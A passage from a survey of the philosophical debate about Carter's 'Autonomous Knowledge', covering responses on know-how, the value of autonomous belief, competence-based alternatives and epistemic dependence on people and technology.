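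*A Problem for Autonomous Know-How* (Robertson 2024) makes a similar complaint about Carter's demand that people grasp the mechanism by which they act. Carter anticipated that this might exclude less sophisticated agents and appealed to Pritchard's work to show that it does not, but Robertson argues that the appeal fails. The idea that people calibrate their inborn faculties over time is not much help with very young children either, because they haven't had time to do so. For example, a newborn can know how to suckle without having calibrated anything. Carter could deny that newborns have know-how, but he can hardly say that about toddlers.

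*Skills and savoir-faire* argues more generally against the same demand. Anti-intellectualism was attractive partly because it let people know how to do things without theorising about them. The paper argues that by requiring an intellectual grasp of one's method, Carter concedes too much to the intellectualists and takes on familiar problems with their view. It concludes that anti-intellectualists do better with the standard theory, on which the ability is enough for know-how. They would then need another response to the cases of Irina and the man with the chip, such as accepting that both have know-how or arguing that neither really has the ability.

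### A drugged chess player

Carter published *Autonomous knowledge: responses to my critics* in the journal *Inquiry* in 2026, according to his University of Glasgow page. He and Jesús Navarro had already written about a similar chess player in *Fake knowledge-how* (2025), without using the autonomy condition. They ask how people can seem to have skills they lack. Their player, Vladimir, wins tournaments by taking Adderall Pro, an imaginary drug that sharpens his concentration and is against the rules. Without it, he would lose focus and finish near the bottom.

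Carter and Navarro say that Vladimir does not know how to play tournament chess, because he lacks a robust ability to do it. That ability requires reliable success when he is in the right shape and situation, and the right shape for a tournament is one that the rules allow. They accept that he knows how to play chess while on the drug, which is a different task. Oddly, it seems Vladimir would then gain know-how overnight if the organisers legalised the drug.

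Another of Carter and Navarro's examples is closer to the man with the chip. Milly, a child celebrated for her paintings, made most of them with nearly total help from her parents. She lacks what Sosa calls the seat of the competence, since the skill behind the paintings is not hers alone. Carter and Navarro could say the same about the man with the chip, which would explain his lack of know-how without adding a separate requirement of autonomy.

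*Fake knowledge-how* is consistent with the book's view, which it never discusses. Carter and Navarro assume that a robust ability is necessary for know-how, but not that it is sufficient, so Carter can still also require guidance control. Vladimir would probably meet that requirement. He chooses his own moves for his own reasons and knows which drug he is taking, so his failing is different from that of the man with the chip. Control also remains important in Carter's 2025 to 2030 project on know-how, which explores the hypothesis that know-how disposes people to "creditworthy control" as well as to success.

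### The value of an autonomous belief

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a guide with a true belief about the road to Larissa will get you there just as well as a guide who knows the way. Philosophers have asked ever since why knowledge is better. The modern value problem is to explain why knowledge is worth more than any of its parts, such as true belief or justified true belief.

Justification does not obviously make a true belief more valuable. Linda Zagzebski compared a true belief to a good cup of espresso, which tastes no better because a reliable machine made it. If we value reliable ways of forming beliefs only because they lead to true ones, reliability seems to add no value to a belief that is already true.

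The problem matters to Carter because he adds an autonomy condition to the account of knowledge. As Morales Carbonell explains, if a belief that meets this condition were no more valuable than a justified true belief that merely avoids Gettier-style luck, critics could say that Carter had no good reason to add it.

Carter's account of why autonomous beliefs are valuable relies on a distinction that Christine Korsgaard drew in 1983, between whether we value something for its own sake and where its value comes from. You might treasure a letter from a dead friend for its own sake, although it is precious only because of who wrote it. Carter thinks that autonomous beliefs are likewise worth having for their own sake because they are part of a larger activity, making oneself into a thinker, which he calls epistemic self-constitution. Heteronomous beliefs are not part of this activity, however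 accurate they are. He doesn't claim that autonomous beliefs are more useful or lead to more true beliefs.

Sylvan notes that this explanation depends on what a belief contributes to, while Carter's definition of autonomy depends on where the belief came from. But suppose someone builds her whole intellectual life around an implanted belief about justice that she can't give up. That belief seems to have done far more to make her the thinker she is than her autonomous belief that it rained on Tuesday. Carter could reply that she hasn't made herself into a thinker if someone else implanted the belief that everything else depends on. That is plausible for a central conviction, but it doesn't explain why the belief about Tuesday's rain should have any special value.

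False beliefs raise a similar difficulty. Someone can reach a false theory through her own careful thinking, and it can shape her mind as much as a true one would. Autonomy then adds the same value to her error as it would to knowledge. This may be acceptable, since Carter only needs autonomy to add value when the other parts of knowledge are present, but it raises the question of whether the value is specifically *epistemic*, meaning tied to knowing and getting things right.

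Sylvan's own account is meant to deal with this. He holds that truth is the fundamental epistemic value. Rational beliefs are valuable because they are a way of respecting the truth, and respecting the truth is valuable because it is a fitting response to something valuable. He compares a rational belief to a morally worthy act, which has value because it expresses respect for persons, even if it does them no good. He extends the theory to autonomy by arguing that manipulation can make a person want something but cannot make her genuinely value it, because her values are part of how she constitutes herself. He concludes that only an autonomous thinker can properly value the truth.

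Carter had objected in the book to Sylvan's earlier version of the theory because an autonomous belief might show a respect for truth that is heteronomous, or imposed from outside. We can imagine scientists implanting a passion for accuracy in a lazy gossip. She then checks every story carefully, and her conclusions seem to be her own, but her respect for truth came from the scientists. Sylvan replies that heteronomous respect is not genuine respect.

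This is hard to believe of the gossip, since she may care about the truth as much as anyone does. But Sylvan is sympathetic to internalism about autonomy, so he can instead say that her respect for the truth is both real and autonomous, because autonomy depends on how her mind works now. Carter can't accept this, because he thinks autonomy also depends on her history. Their disagreement about value is thus partly the same as their disagreement about Ann and Beth. Sylvan still regards the two accounts of value as compatible, and suggests that his could explain why self-constitution has epistemic value in particular.

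In *The self saves the day!*, Pedersen and Graham (2024) also concentrate on value. They are not convinced that knowledge requires autonomy, but they grant it for the sake of argument and criticise what Carter builds on it. Their subtitle refers to value pluralism, the view that there is more than one fundamental value, and to "the encroachment of the self on knowledge", both of which bear on Carter's solution. He does not derive the value of self-constitution from the value of truth, so knowledge on his account is valuable in two separate ways. He can therefore easily explain why knowledge is worth more than a true belief that is not autonomous. It is less clear why the extra value should belong to knowledge, since an autonomous belief would have it even if it were not knowledge.

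Morales Carbonell asks whether people in a future where implanted beliefs were common would have any reason to regard such beliefs as deficient, and whether they should keep autonomous belief as an ideal. If the implants were reliable, these people would have plenty of true beliefs, and Sylvan would have to say that they lacked a proper respect for the truth. Carter would say that they had done less to make themselves into thinkers. They might reasonably regret this about their lives as a whole without minding that a device gave them a particular belief about the temperature outside.

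## Reviews and later work, 2022 to 2026: is a separate autonomy condition needed?

The reviewers admired *Autonomous Knowledge* more than they agreed with it. Sylvan calls it "a major advance in epistemology" and thinks Carter has shown that one central kind of knowledge requires autonomy, but not that this requirement is new. Tweedt recommends it to anyone interested in knowledge and enhancement technology. Morales Carbonell finds it meticulous and full of ideas, though he has doubts about its reliance on the majority verdict.

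They share a doubt about whether knowledge requires autonomy as a further condition. Tweedt suggests that autonomy might be part of an existing condition. Perhaps a person's justification has to be her own, or perhaps a state that a device produces in her isn't really her belief. Sylvan and Pritchard develop arguments for suggestions like these.

### Competence under compulsion

Sosa calls a belief *apt* when it is true because of the believer's competence, and he defines knowledge as apt belief. Sylvan argues that whenever Truetemp lacks knowledge, Sosa can say that Truetemp's belief is not apt. Carter himself says the device bypasses Truetemp's competences, so they can't explain why the belief is true. Carter defines autonomy using Sosa's notion of competence, and Sylvan thinks Carter could have derived the autonomy condition from Sosa's theory alone.

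Other theories allow the same move. Ralph Wedgwood holds that a person knows something when she believes correctly precisely because she believes rationally. Some philosophers, including Sylvan, also build competence into justification. On their view, a good reason justifies a belief only if the believer holds it through a competence in responding to reasons, and not merely because the reason caused it. The version of Truetemp whose device makes him infer the temperature from the soft tar would then lack justification too, because the device makes the inference for him.

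Carter usually answers a proposed condition by imagining a device that satisfies it. Sylvan replies that Carter can't do so here, just as a critic couldn't imagine a device that compels someone to satisfy Carter's own definition of autonomy. Sylvan thinks a belief that manifests competence cannot also be the result of compulsion.

That depends on what compulsion means. If someone holds your eyes open in front of a red card, you can't help believing that the card is red, but your belief still comes from your good eyesight. Carter's draft similarly suggests that the fully integrated implant may give Truetemp a real ability, which the device then compels him to exercise. But Carter's definition concerns beliefs that bypass a person's competences. If the new ability is Truetemp's own, his belief does not bypass his competences and is autonomous by that definition. If the ability is not his own,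 Sosa can deny that the belief is apt. The two conditions give the same result either way, as Sylvan needs them to, but neither specifies when an ability that a device created belongs to the person who has it.

The two conditions give different results in some cases. Suppose brainwashers leave a woman with an unshakeable belief that her brother is in Lisbon, and she later runs into him there. She now holds the belief partly because she can see him, so on Sylvan's version of Sosa's theory she knows where he is. On Carter's definition her belief is still heteronomous, because she acquired it in a way that bypassed her competences and still can't shed it. So the autonomy condition doesn't strictly follow from Sosa's, but here it gives the wrong answer. Carter could say that she acquires the belief afresh when she sees her brother, but then the two conditions give the same result.

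Evidentialists are in a weaker position than Sosa. They think a belief's justification depends only on how well it fits the person's evidence. They can explain the original Truetemp, who has no evidence about the temperature. They can probably also explain the version with the implanted belief about tar, if an unsupported belief can't support another. But if Ann's and Beth's minds don't differ, they have the same evidence, so an evidentialist must count both as justified. Carter agrees that Beth is justified but denies that she knows.

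### Whether Truetemp really believes it

Pritchard treats Carter's problem as one about extended knowledge. If a device can be part of how a person knows things, engineers could seemingly install knowledge in her directly. He replies that virtue theories already exclude this when extended knowledge is properly understood, because the resulting belief must be attributable to the person's own cognitive agency.

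This works well against a crude implant. In the fully integrated case, Pritchard could say that the temperature process has not integrated with Truetemp's thinking, because the device has taken over the thinking that the process was supposed to integrate with. That seems right, but it comes close to saying that the new thinking is not autonomous, and an account of integration that relies on this judgement already includes Carter's condition.

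Pritchard also objects that Carter uses the word "belief" too loosely. In everyday talk we say that people believe their delusions and that they believe they have hands, although Wittgenstein suggested that we do not hold such basic certainties for reasons. Pritchard thinks that knowledge requires a narrower kind of belief, which he calls "K-apt". This is, roughly, a belief that a person could not keep while recognising that she had no reason to think it true.

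The original Truetemp would presumably go on thinking "104 degrees" even if he noticed that he had no reason to. If so, his state is more like a delusion than a K-apt belief, and he lacks knowledge on any theory that requires K-apt belief. This explanation has the advantage of not depending on virtue epistemology, but it doesn't obviously cover the integrated Truetemp or Beth, whose attitudes do respond to reasons. To cover them, Pritchard would have to add that the responsiveness must be their own, which raises the question about integration again.

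### A Kantian alternative

Sylvan also defends internalism about autonomy, which Carter calls a "non-starter". Sylvan agrees that a brainwasher could install Frankfurt's kind of endorsement, but he thinks internalists can do without endorsement. He prefers a Kantian view, on which a person thinks autonomously over time if she uses her own rational capacities to handle her evidence as reason requires at every moment. Those capacities are features of her mind, so on this view her autonomy doesn't depend on anything outside it.

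On this view, *why* someone holds a belief still matters, but this means the reason that supports the belief now, not the events that led to it. Sylvan compares Beth's brainwashing to the influence of an ordinary upbringing. Jason Stanley has written that he knows the value of democracy only because of his ideology and upbringing. If such an influence is compatible with knowledge, Sylvan sees no reason why Beth's strange encounter with the scientists should not be.

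Stanley's upbringing presumably gave him years of arguments and examples to think about, whereas the scientists gave Beth none. Sylvan's own view can explain part of this difference. While the scientists were changing her mind, Beth was not handling evidence as reason requires, so her thinking over the whole period was not autonomous, even if her present belief is. Carter may be reacting to that lapse when he judges that Beth doesn't know. It is harder to say whether the lapse should still count against her belief years later.

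Sylvan thinks his account also explains more. Carter's definition lists things that must not have happened to a belief, and Sylvan wants to explain what makes a belief autonomous when none of them has happened, which he thinks is rationality.

### What cats know

A cat knows that there is a mouse behind the fridge. Sosa calls this *animal* knowledge, which requires a competent true belief but no reflection on it. People also have a lot of it. *Reflective* knowledge requires more, including some grasp of how reliable one is. Sylvan finds it hard to believe that animal knowledge requires autonomy. If only reflective knowledge requires it, we need to know why.

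Sosa's theory suggests that reflective knowledge involves justified judgement, and that a judgement must be autonomous to be justified. Carter can't say this, because he holds that autonomy is independent of justification. He can't simply appeal to competence either, since cats also have competences. Sylvan points out that the beliefs of cats that are paranoid or have had too much catnip do not manifest competence. His explanation is that the relevant human competences belong to reason, but that leads back to his Kantian view.

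Carter can reply that his definition is negative, so a healthy cat's belief about the mouse easily meets it, because nothing bypassed the cat's competences. Animal knowledge is therefore not a counterexample to the autonomy condition. But Carter says that autonomous beliefs are valuable because they are part of making oneself into a thinker, and cats don't do that. It also seems less strange to credit a cat with knowledge from an implant than to credit Truetemp with it. If surgeons gave a cat a reliable mouse detector, and the cat always went straight to the right spot, many people would say that it knew where the mouse was. If Truetemp's case strikes us differently, our expectations of a reflective person are probably part of the reason, as Sylvan thinks.

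### A slogan that rhymes

Schwengerer accepts that knowledge requires autonomy but argues that beliefs can be partly autonomous. The argument relies on *processing fluency*, the ease with which people take in information. In a 1999 experiment, Reber and Schwarz showed people simple statements, such as "Lima is in Peru", in colours that were either easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often. In 2000, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found that people rated unfamiliar sayings as more accurate when they rhymed ("Woes unite foes") than when they didn't ("Woes unite enemies"), at least when nobody had warned them about the effect.

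Legibility and rhyme have nothing to do with truth, so responding to them is not a competence. But people who respond to them are usually also thinking about the content. Schwengerer argues that in such cases the process only partly bypasses their competences.

Tom is looking for work during an election campaign and wants to know why there are so few jobs. Some politicians blame an intricate underground conspiracy. Others blame a recession and have put the slogan "Recession in session" up at every truck stop. Tom thinks through the arguments, which are not quite enough to convince him, but the recession story is so much easier to follow that it feels obviously correct. He becomes so confident that almost nothing could change his mind. Ella is an economist in the same situation. The slogan has the same effect on her, but the arguments alone would have convinced her.

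Schwengerer says that Ella knows a recession is to blame and Tom doesn't, even if the recession story is true and well supported. But he grants that Tom's problem may be luck rather than a lack of autonomy, since Tom would have believed a false story if it had been the easier one. To remove the luck, Schwengerer returns to Truetemp and gives him a device that assists his natural sense of temperature. The device makes detecting the temperature so effortless that Truetemp believes the room is exactly 22.32°C. If it had taken more effort, he would have been unsure and formed no belief.

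To exclude this belief, Schwengerer extends the first clause of Carter's definition to cover competences that are "doxastically inert", meaning that they do not determine on their own whether the person forms the belief. Unlike Ella's competences, Tom's are inert in this sense.

The amendment handles Tom and Ella well, but it may exclude too much. A short-sighted woman puts on her glasses and reads the number on an approaching bus. Without them she would have been unsure and formed no belief, so her eyesight doesn't determine on its own what she believes. She still knows which bus is coming. One could reply that glasses make the number easier to read by bringing in accurate information, unlike a rhyme. But the assisted Truetemp's device is accurate too, so he seems to be more like the woman than like Tom. (The woman can also drop her belief easily, which would save it under Carter's second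 clause, but that can hardly be why she knows.)

As Schwengerer notes, the amendment builds an idea from virtue epistemology into the definition of autonomy. The believer's competences must now have ultimately determined the belief, whereas before it was enough that nothing bypassed them. This makes the condition much more like Sosa's, which gives some support to Sylvan's claim that Carter didn't need a separate autonomy condition.

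### Trusting the verdict

All these arguments treat judgements about cases as evidence. In 2008 Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg published an experiment suggesting that judgements about Truetemp are unstable. Compared with people who read Truetemp's story first, those who had just read about a clear case of knowledge were less willing to say that he knows the temperature, and those who had just read about someone who clearly lacks knowledge were more willing. In 2021 Adrian Ziółkowski reported that he could not reproduce the effect.

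Even if the original verdict is stable, it gives Carter limited support. Readers may deny that Lehrer's Truetemp has knowledge simply because he has no reason for his belief, and Sosa, Pritchard and the evidentialists can all accept that explanation. Carter needs people to still deny knowledge when the device also supplies the reasons and the integration, and the experiments on Lehrer's story don't test whether they do.

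Morales Carbonell suggests asking what purpose a community would have in tracking which beliefs are autonomous. One possible answer comes from the debate about intellectual autonomy as a virtue. Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, reports Alessandra Tanesini's view that only an autonomous person can be an informant, because only she is answerable for what she believes. Anyone else is at best a source of information, like a thermometer. Truetemp's neighbours could safely ask him whether to take a coat, but if he were wrong, he could not explain his mistake or take responsibility for it. Tanesini's view is about people, but it could explain why we care where their particular beliefs come from.

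This purpose might not justify a condition on all knowledge. Morales Carbonell suggests that autonomy could be an optional, higher standard that we apply only when it matters. A court might require autonomy of a witness, while a hiker asking about the weather might not care. He anticipates Carter's reply that the same argument could be used to make justification optional too.

How people ordinarily talk about ignorance raises a related difficulty. If ignorance is a lack of knowledge, Truetemp is ignorant of the temperature, which is an odd thing to say about someone who is always right about it. If ignorance is the lack of a true belief, he neither knows the temperature nor is ignorant of it. The University of Glasgow lists a paper by Carter and Oscar Piedrahita, *Ignorance and autonomous belief*, which the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* accepted in 2025.

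### Depending on other people and tools

Carter's *Autonomous Knowledge* allows for reliance on other people, although its title could suggest a defence of self-reliance. *Autonomy and knowledge*, Vega-Encabo's commentary on the book, describes it as a response to radical enhancement and to epistemic dependence that is "undue". A belief that you get from a trustworthy friend is autonomous by Carter's definition, and Carter (2017), in *Intellectual autonomy, epistemic dependence and cognitive enhancement*, had already said that intellectual autonomy, as a virtue, does not require anyone to form beliefs in isolation.

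Vega-Encabo's earlier account of the virtue fits this. As Levy summarises it, a thinker shows her autonomy above all in deciding when to make up her own mind and when to defer. A patient who can't interpret her own scan may still be good at choosing whose interpretation to accept.

Levy thinks "autonomy" is the wrong name for this virtue. He imagines philosophers on another planet who praise a virtue called "shouting down", which they define as refusing to listen to the right people at the right time. They explain that it usually requires respectful listening. Their theory may be unobjectionable, but the name would encourage people to interrupt. Levy argues that "intellectual autonomy" similarly encourages people to "do your own research" when they should trust experts. He proposes "intellectual interdependence" instead, a term he takes from Heather Battaly. Battaly regards autonomy and interdependence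 as two virtues, but Levy argues that interdependence makes a separate virtue of autonomy unnecessary.

Levy's criticism does not apply to Carter's condition on knowledge. He says he is discussing only the virtue that governs how we rely on one another, and that "autonomy" may mean something quite different in other debates. Even if everyone adopted his new name for the virtue, the question of whether Truetemp knows the temperature would still be open.

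Kawall (2024), in *Epistemic Autonomy and the Shaping of Our Epistemic Lives*, defends autonomy as a much broader virtue, which also covers the questions people choose to investigate and the methods they use. It involves self-governance, authenticity, self-creation and a degree of independence, and it must reliably lead to things such as knowledge. Brainwashing undermines it, but so do milder pressures. In one of Kawall's examples, a First Nations student at a compulsory residential school learns the settlers' methods and loses the chance to learn those of her own community. She may feel alienated from what she learns. Kawall thinks her autonomy has suffered but accepts that she gains knowledge. Carter can agree that she gains knowledge, since his objection to Christman was similar. A person can therefore largely lack autonomy in Kawall's sense and still have the knowledge in question.

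Carter and Levy worked together on a project about autonomy and dependence that began in September 2022. *Brainpower*, a post Carter wrote for the project, discusses Michael Lynch's story about a society whose members get all their information from devices in their brains. When a disaster destroys the network, they are helpless. The obvious moral is that people should keep their own memories in practice. Carter answers with a story in which a virus makes human memories dissolve after a few days, and the people who cope best are those who keep good digital diaries. He adds that the disappearance of some mental skills is no great loss, since hardly anyone today needs to memorise whole books of poetry, as some Romans did for a living, or to operate a comptometer, a mechanical calculator that offices used until about the 1970s. He concludes that the kind of autonomy worth valuing includes skill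 in relying on other people and on tools.

Carter and Levy's book *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others* (2026) argues that autonomy worth having *requires* dependence on other people and on technology, and that people govern their own beliefs and attention partly through relationships and institutions. Its topics include artificial intelligence, nudging, group collaboration and technology that hijacks attention. According to the project's page at the Uehiro Oxford Institute, MIT Press published the book open access on 13 October 2026. The subtitle, *Epistemic Autonomy Beyond the Myth of Independence*, still includes the word "autonomy", which Levy had wanted to replace.

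Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) also apply an account of this kind to AI. In *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, they ask whether someone who gets an instant answer from an AI system has understood anything or merely copied it. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree, as Schwengerer does, and count both working things out for oneself and trusting others with good reason as features of it.

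The thesis of the 2026 book is compatible with Carter's 2022 definition, which doesn't count dependence as a fault but does distinguish between ways of depending on the same device. Suppose two women in Lynch's society look up the boiling point of ethanol. One has learned when the network tends to be wrong, and she would reject an answer that conflicted with what she knew of chemistry. The other accepts any answer the network gives and couldn't stop believing it if she tried. They rely on the network equally, and both get the right answer, but on Carter's definition only the first woman's belief is autonomous.
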